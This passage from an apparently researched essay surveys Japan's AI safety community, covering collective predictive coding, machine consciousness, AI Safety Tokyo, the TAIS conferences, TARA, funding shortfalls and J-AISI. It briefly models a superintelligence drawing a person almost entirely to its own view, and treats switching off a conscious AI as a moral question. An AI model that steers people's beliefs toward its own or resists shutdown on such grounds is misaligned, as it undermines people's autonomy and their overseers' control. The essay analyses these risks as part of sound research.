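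This would give Takahashi's "harmonious society" a definition that researchers could calculate. It also suits a world in which AI writes, spreads and checks much of what people read, as Hayashi observes in his 2025 slides. AI therefore already helps to form the beliefs that people share.

However, a stable society could still be bad for humans. In a very simple model, a person and a superintelligence hold views at 0 and 10 on a scale. In each round, the person moves halfway towards the superintelligence's view, and the superintelligence moves 1 per cent of the way towards the person's. They soon reach a stable agreement at about 9.8, which means the person has moved almost all the way to the superintelligence's original view. Measuring stability or prediction wouldn't reveal this problem, so researchers would also need to measure how much influence each side has.

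Like Yamakawa's society of AI agents, the model assumes that its agents act in good faith. In the naming game, a robot that never accepted another robot's words would impose its own language on the group, and a superintelligence could impose its beliefs in the same way.

A further difficulty is that alignment is mainly about goals, while Taniguchi's theory is about beliefs and symbols. Two chess players can agree completely on the rules and the position and still want opposite results. Hayashi could reply with active inference, a theory by the British neuroscientist Karl Friston that treats an agent's goals as expectations about what it will experience. The empowerment paper uses the same theory, arguing that AIXI's planning amounts to reducing free energy. If goals are a kind of expectation, a group might negotiate them as it negotiates names, though calling a goal an expectation doesn't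 give anyone a reason to change it.

Collective predictive coding has won recognition abroad. Hayashi reports that Friston praised it warmly in February 2025 and that the journal *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* chose Taniguchi's paper as one of its best of 2024. This is good evidence that specialists take it seriously as a theory of communication, but not that it would apply to a superintelligence, which is very different from robots naming objects.

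The 2026 paper on symbiotic alignment continues this work. Taniguchi also sits on the council of the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter. This line of research has the strongest claim to a Japanese origin of any at ALIGN. Taniguchi supplied the method, although he built on predictive coding and Friston's ideas. The question of how humans could live stably alongside superintelligence continues Yamakawa's earlier work.

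### Consciousness and who counts

Takahashi's map of alignment research also includes artificial consciousness, and he lists a 2024 preprint by Kanai and Fujisawa, *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, among ALIGN's projects. Kanai and Fujisawa argue that a good theory should determine whether any fully described system is conscious. Most existing theories can't do this because they depend on what parts of the brain do. According to one popular theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. To apply that to a computer, someone has to decide what counts as broadcasting, and people could disagree. Kanai and Fujisawa want mathematical definitions that depend only on the system itself.

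A theory like this would help researchers judge whether a language model is conscious. Language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so a model could claim to be conscious whether or not it was. Researchers would therefore need evidence from inside the system. A neural network is easier to study than a brain in one respect, since its developers can read every parameter.

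The result would matter most for Takahashi's society of humans, AI and AGI, because people would have to decide whose interests count. If a conscious program ran in a million copies, and each copy counted as much as a person, their combined interests could outweigh those of a large city. Switching the program off would then be a moral question as well as a safety measure. If people wrongly thought it was conscious, they might accept real danger to protect something that can't be harmed.

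Knowing whether a machine is conscious would be of little help in judging whether it is safe, because the arguments about power-seeking apply equally to a machine that feels nothing. Research on consciousness therefore can't replace research on control or values.

A universal theory would also be hard to test. Scientists can check a theory against people's reports of what they experience, but for a machine they have no independent answer to compare it with. The field is international, and philosophers abroad have also connected it with the treatment of AI. Kanai and Fujisawa contributed the demand that a theory be universal, and Araya gave the subject an unusually prominent place in a group devoted to alignment.

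## AI Safety Tokyo, the newer groups and their funding

Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer who spoke Japanese, started AI Safety Tokyo on his own. He paid for its first year himself because visa problems kept him from seeking grants. In a fundraising appeal after that year, AI Safety Tokyo said he was the only person in Japan inclined to work on AI safety, as far as he could tell from "some light research".

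By then Yamakawa had been talking publicly about badly specified goals for more than seven years, and Takahashi had published his scenarios for machine intelligence. Rogers could easily have missed both, since much of that work was in Japanese and appeared under the heading of AGI. But his remark is good evidence that AI Safety Tokyo, at least, didn't grow out of the older community.

AI Safety Tokyo probably began around the turn of 2023. The group gives January 2023 as its starting date on its website, but on the Effective Altruism Forum it dates its social events and weekly discussions from 2022. In the appeal, Rogers puts the start three months before the March 2023 conference.

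### A seminar in English

In its first year AI Safety Tokyo held 47 weekly study sessions, each with 4 to 13 people. Fifty-two people came, 31 of them more than once, and Yudkowsky was one of four guest lecturers. According to a later progress report, about 100 people had attended since the founding. The sessions were monthly by then but still averaged seven people, and the group had 13 regular members. Rogers moved back to Britain in late 2024, and Koskinen is now the volunteer director.

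Most members already have careers. They include software engineers at Google and Amazon, a technology lawyer and a physicist at the University of Tokyo. The group thinks this makes it unusual, because most local safety groups attract students and recent graduates. Mid-career people have more skills to offer but also more to lose by changing jobs, and the group says many of its regulars can't find safety work in Japan.

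By early 2024, Masayuki "Moon" Nagai, a member of the group, was hosting an online alignment study group in Japanese. Some months later, Takahashi announced what he called the first alignment course in Japanese.

Almost all the readings in AI Safety Tokyo's English seminar come from abroad. The 30 past sessions listed on the seminar page cover Anthropic's papers on the inner workings of its models, the American scenario *AI 2027*, and an essay arguing that interpretability is far less useful than its popularity suggests. Only five sessions were about Japan or work done there. Four dealt with law, copyright or business, and the fifth was Hayashi's talk on power-seeking.

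At his most ambitious, Rogers hoped to make the group a hub for Asia that found talented people and sent them wherever they could do the most good, quite possibly outside Japan. By his count, the group had moved at least four academics and professionals towards safety work. One was looking for a job on the safety team of a large AI company. Another was working closely with ALIGN, which Rogers described at the time as a new funding organization but which has since turned out to be short of money.

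### From Tokyo to Oxford

AI Safety Tokyo ran two international conferences with Noeon Research, a Tokyo company that employs Rogers. Noeon is the main corporate backer of Japan's safety conference. Like WBAI, it wants to build AGI, and it is working on a general reasoning system that people can inspect.

| | Tokyo, April 2024 | Tokyo, April 2025 | Oxford, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two days | One afternoon | One day |
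| Size | 105 people in the room | 120 seats | Up to 300 people in the room |
| Speakers from organizations in Japan | One of the nine whom the organizers name | One of two | None of eight |

The announcement for the first one, AI Safety Tokyo's *TAIS 2024*, promised access to Japanese specialists whom people abroad often overlook, in singular learning theory, collective behaviour, artificial life and consciousness. The 18 talks covered six research agendas:

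- mechanistic interpretability of trained networks
- developmental interpretability
- scalable oversight
- agent foundations, the attempt to design AI that is provably safe
- causal incentives, the study of what an AI system has reason to influence
- artificial life

The list included artificial life but not consciousness. Developmental interpretability uses Watanabe's mathematics, but the speakers the organizers name from that field, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, had helped to found it abroad. Of the nine speakers named, only Manuel Baltieri of Araya was from an organization in Japan. There were 19 speakers in all, and the organizers may have named mainly those whom foreign readers would recognize, so the share from Japan could be higher.

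Most attendees at the 2024 conference lived in Japan, but only 20 per cent were native Japanese speakers, according to the organizers' report, *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well*. A year earlier, 27 of the 48 people at the Japan AI Alignment Conference were from the Japanese side. Araya had picked those guests, whereas the 2024 conference was open. The 2024 organizers had looked into simultaneous interpretation but found it too expensive. They suspected that Japanese speakers who wouldn't enjoy an event in English had stayed at home, or that migrants were more interested in AI safety than Japanese nationals.

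Attendees were mostly pleased. The organizers received 68 replies to their survey, 26 of them from people new to AI safety. They give the response rate as 58 per cent, although 68 out of 105 is 65 per cent. The organizers had also wanted experienced researchers to get more out of the event than they had in 2023. Of the 15 speakers who replied, 13 thought it had been worth their time. About 45 per cent of the attendees who answered said they had met a new research collaborator, though the organizers thought it was too early to know whether any useful research would follow.

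Attendees with weaker English found the talks harder but were about as satisfied as everyone else. The organizers attributed their satisfaction to the networking. The survey can't show how people who stayed away because of the language would have felt.

The 2025 meeting came closest to an even split. The Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* lists two 105-minute workshops. Kanai led one on consciousness and links between brains, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety organization, led the other on the risks of advanced AI. The organizers also invited papers on Watanabe's theory, artificial life, artificial consciousness and AI governance for Japan.

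In 2026 the conference moved to Oxford. The event page, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*, lists Noeon and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as partners and MATS as sponsor, but lists AI Safety Tokyo as neither. Noeon's chief executive, Andrei Krutikov, sat on a panel that Rogers moderated, but no session was about Japan. The governance panel covered the United States, China and the European Union, and another talk covered cooperation between China and the West.

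Koskinen thinks that Noeon could pitch the conference in Oxford because it had gone well in Tokyo, and that Tokyo had no funded groups to keep it there. Rogers's return to Britain and Noeon's British subsidiary probably also made the move easier.

### Shiba AI Lab, AGI Hub and TARA Tokyo

Koskinen lists Japan's safety organizations by size. J-AISI comes first, followed by Shiba AI Lab, a group of independent technical researchers, AI Safety Tokyo and ALIGN. AGI Hub and TARA Tokyo are smaller. The order gives a rough idea of who is active, but not of how good their research is.

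TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, trains people who can't leave their jobs or studies for a fellowship overseas. Participants meet on Saturdays for 14 weeks in cities around Asia and the Pacific, work through ARENA, a practical alignment course from London, and finish with their own project. TARA accepted about 75 people across six cities, including Tokyo, for its first round of 2026.

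The programme's results look good so far. In announcing the second round, Broeren reports that nine of the 15 graduates from 2025 whom TARA tracked had found a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. The sample is small and covers the whole programme, so it doesn't show how people in Tokyo will fare. Tokyo was one of 12 possible cities for the second round, and TARA planned to choose among them by the number and strength of applicants.

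Graduates in Tokyo may then have nowhere to work. Koskinen writes that many people come to Japan from overseas, do independent safety research for about six months, find that they can't get funding, and leave the field. He knows roughly a dozen such people. Since he has talked to only about a third of the community, he expects the real number to be two to four times that, or roughly 24 to 48. Some had already completed MATS or ARENA, so the field also loses what those programmes spent on training them.

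### Where the $2.1 million comes from

Koskinen spent about 120 hours in 2026 on the finances and grant applications of Japanese safety groups and independent researchers. He thought they could hire about 35 researchers and ten other staff in 2027, and estimated that they would be about $2.1 million short of what they could use well that year. The $2.1 million figure leaves out J-AISI.

He calls himself an interested party because he runs one of the groups that would benefit. He also published his spreadsheet and had several people from the community help refine it, so his figures are easier to check than those in most funding appeals.

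His claim that researchers in Japan are cheaper rests on a short calculation:

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly salary | $40,000 (6.5 million yen) | $80,000 to $110,000 |
| Employer's extra costs | About 50% | About 30% |
| Total per person | $60,000 | $105,000 to $140,000 |

Koskinen gets his range of 1.8 to 2.3 by dividing the American totals by the Japanese one. However, the Japanese salary is the average for a mid-career researcher in any field, while the American one comes from advertisements for entry-level research posts. Comparing people at the same career stage might make Japan look even cheaper. But someone who can do AI research in Tokyo could join a well-paid start-up, as Koskinen says, and might not accept the average salary.

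The savings also depend on the exchange rate. His conversion implies about 162 yen to the dollar. At 130 yen, the same researcher would cost $75,000, and the ratio of American to Japanese costs would fall to between 1.4 and 1.9. Hiring in Japan would still be cheaper, but a funder who promised salaries for several years would take on currency risk.

The total is roughly consistent with the number of hires. Forty-five people at $60,000 each would cost $2.7 million, $600,000 more than the gap. Part-time hires or money the groups already have could account for the difference.

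Much of the $2.1 million would pay for growth. Koskinen puts the minimum for clearing the groups' operational bottlenecks at $426,000, about a fifth of the total, and says he would cut two research grants first if the money fell short. He also expects the full sum to increase Japan's impact at least tenfold. That estimate is much harder to support than the salary figures, because there is no agreed way to measure a country's impact on AI safety.

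He has more direct evidence that money is scarce. People close to him submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded. The group had trouble raising money earlier too. Rogers suggested in his appeal that the going rate for a year of such work was $60,000 to $95,000, but he received no bids. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, named AI Safety Tokyo on its website as the kind of project it would like to support, but had not funded it by the group's later progress report.

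Funders might have rejected the applications because they know too little about Japan, because the applications were weak, or because competition is just as hard everywhere. Comparing the success rate with that of similar applicants in another country, such as Australia, would help separate these explanations. The sample consists of people Koskinen knows, so it could also miss Japanese researchers who won grants without telling him.

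AI Safety Tokyo said in its progress report that it lacked people with time and energy more than it lacked money, while Koskinen ranks the lack of money first. The two accounts overlap, since the group added that a salary would buy someone's time. But they suggest different remedies, because a grant helps only if a suitable person is ready to take the job.

Koskinen proposes a Japanese non-profit to collect donations and distribute them to the groups. Past research grants usually covered only 6 to 12 months, which some researchers found too insecure compared with a company job. With a reserve, the non-profit could promise them funding for longer. It would need independent people to decide on grants, because the community is so small that the likely organizers would often be judging their colleagues or themselves.

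### What J-AISI does with public money

J-AISI, the institute at the top of Koskinen's list, has its secretariat inside a government agency for information technology. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced the institute in December 2023, a month after the British government's AI Safety Summit. It opened in February 2024 as the third such institute, after those in Britain and the United States. J-AISI (2025) says that the secretariat includes many people on loan from ministries and companies. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

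According to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers, compared with about 200 at its British counterpart. Koskinen gives a similar figure of 31 for April. J-AISI attributes its staff shortage to a lack of AI specialists and limits on civil servants' pay.

The government wants J-AISI to grow quickly. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has instructed two ministers to aim for a staff of 200, as in Britain, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a paper on strengthening the institute. A subcommittee of her party proposed 60 staff as a first step and wanted the institute to be free to pay experts more than civil servants.

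According to Koskinen, J-AISI's funding rose from ¥380 million in the 2024 supplementary budget to ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in the 2025 one. Official papers support the general picture. In its plan *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry, METI, acknowledges that the institute lacked capacity because of weak staffing and a weak budget. A December 2025 budget paper from Japan's Cabinet Office lists the strengthening of J-AISI under a ¥24 billion heading for AI governance. That total is large enough to include the ¥8.8 billion but doesn't confirm it, because the heading also covers work on disinformation and aid to South-East Asian countries.

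If he is right, J-AISI received about 27 times the combined funding shortfall of all the other groups. The comparison makes J-AISI look a little stronger than it is, because most of the money is new and it has not yet hired the people to spend it.

J-AISI has mostly published practical guidance for companies and officials:

- guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
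- comparisons of Japanese guidelines with the risk framework of an American standards agency
- a guidebook on data quality and a survey of known attacks on AI systems
- an evaluation tool that anyone can download and adapt, from September 2025
- a guide for companies that appoint a chief AI officer, from March 2026

It also took part in joint tests with institutes in other countries, and signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025.

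Koskinen says that J-AISI has published no evaluations of frontier models, the most capable current systems, and runs no grant programmes. Its annual report is consistent with both claims, since it lists building an environment for third-party evaluation as future work and describes no grant programmes. The government has higher ambitions for the institute, which the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) calls an indispensable public third party for checking AI.

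J-AISI's definition of AI safety helps to explain its choices. The definition covers fairness, privacy, security, transparency, and physical, psychological and economic risks to society, but not extinction or loss of control. This guidance would be much more useful to a company worried about leaking customers' data than to someone trying to stop a superintelligence from seeking power.

Outside J-AISI, state money for safety research goes mainly to national laboratories and companies. AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"* describes a project on safety evaluation that the state funding agency NEDO commissioned for 2025 and early 2026. Citadel AI, which sells tools for testing and managing AI systems, reported a NEDO commission for safety research in October 2025. One of its founders, Kenny Song, is on AI Safety Tokyo's list of members and guests.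 People from the newer community can therefore get public money, but having a company makes this easier.

Koskinen doubts that J-AISI could fund the non-profits. People with good contacts there told him about its overhead and said its staff are too busy with routine work to think about the bigger picture. Persuading J-AISI or the Cabinet Office would take a lot of personal contact, and nobody he knows wants to do that unpaid. For now, J-AISI and the non-profits mostly run events together.

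### Do foreign grants bring foreign agendas?

Researchers in these groups who need grants mostly have to ask funders in the United States or Britain. Those funders can judge a proposal on interpretability more easily than one on symbiosis with a superintelligence, because they know interpretability research and the people who do it. Caleb Parikh had trouble judging even the Japanese guest list for the 2023 conference. Applicants therefore have a reason to propose work that funders will recognize.

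Volunteers have a different reason to borrow, which is limited time. Someone with two free evenings a week can more easily use an existing reading list or course than develop a research programme. AI Safety Tokyo's seminars and TARA's use of ARENA both fit this pattern. The Oxford conference also fits the suspicion about money, since it no longer had Japanese speakers when its partners and sponsor changed.

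The founder's contacts and the use of English probably explain AI Safety Tokyo's ties abroad better than grants do. The group was already inviting guests like Yudkowsky when Rogers was paying for everything himself, and foreign funders have given its circle almost nothing since. Those funders might have influenced what people proposed, but they can't have steered much research by paying for it. Noeon and Reaktor Japan, which both have offices in Tokyo, sponsored the 2024 conference, and most of the speakers the organizers name still came from abroad.

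A lack of money evidently doesn't force a group to import its whole research agenda. ALIGN also depends on volunteers and has little money, and it too teaches foreign alignment research. But it works in Japanese, its leaders have their own research programmes, and it has taken up Yamakawa's ideas about symbiosis and Taniguchi's theory of shared beliefs.

Japanese money doesn't guarantee a Japanese agenda either. J-AISI translated the American risk framework and matched Japan's guidelines to it so that companies could work in both countries. The national laboratories have somewhat more local priorities. J-AISI (2025) lists one laboratory's work on checking language models' output against the web, and another's dataset for evaluating the models' safety. Public funding seems to steer researchers towards problems that ministries and companies have today, and away from Yamakawa's questions and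 most of the questions AI Safety Tokyo reads about.

The 20 to 25 applications would be the best place to look for a funder's influence. Researchers could ask each applicant what they had wanted to study before writing the application, then compare that with what they proposed. If people who wanted to work on artificial life or machine consciousness had applied to do interpretability instead, foreign funders would have changed Japanese research even without funding any of it.
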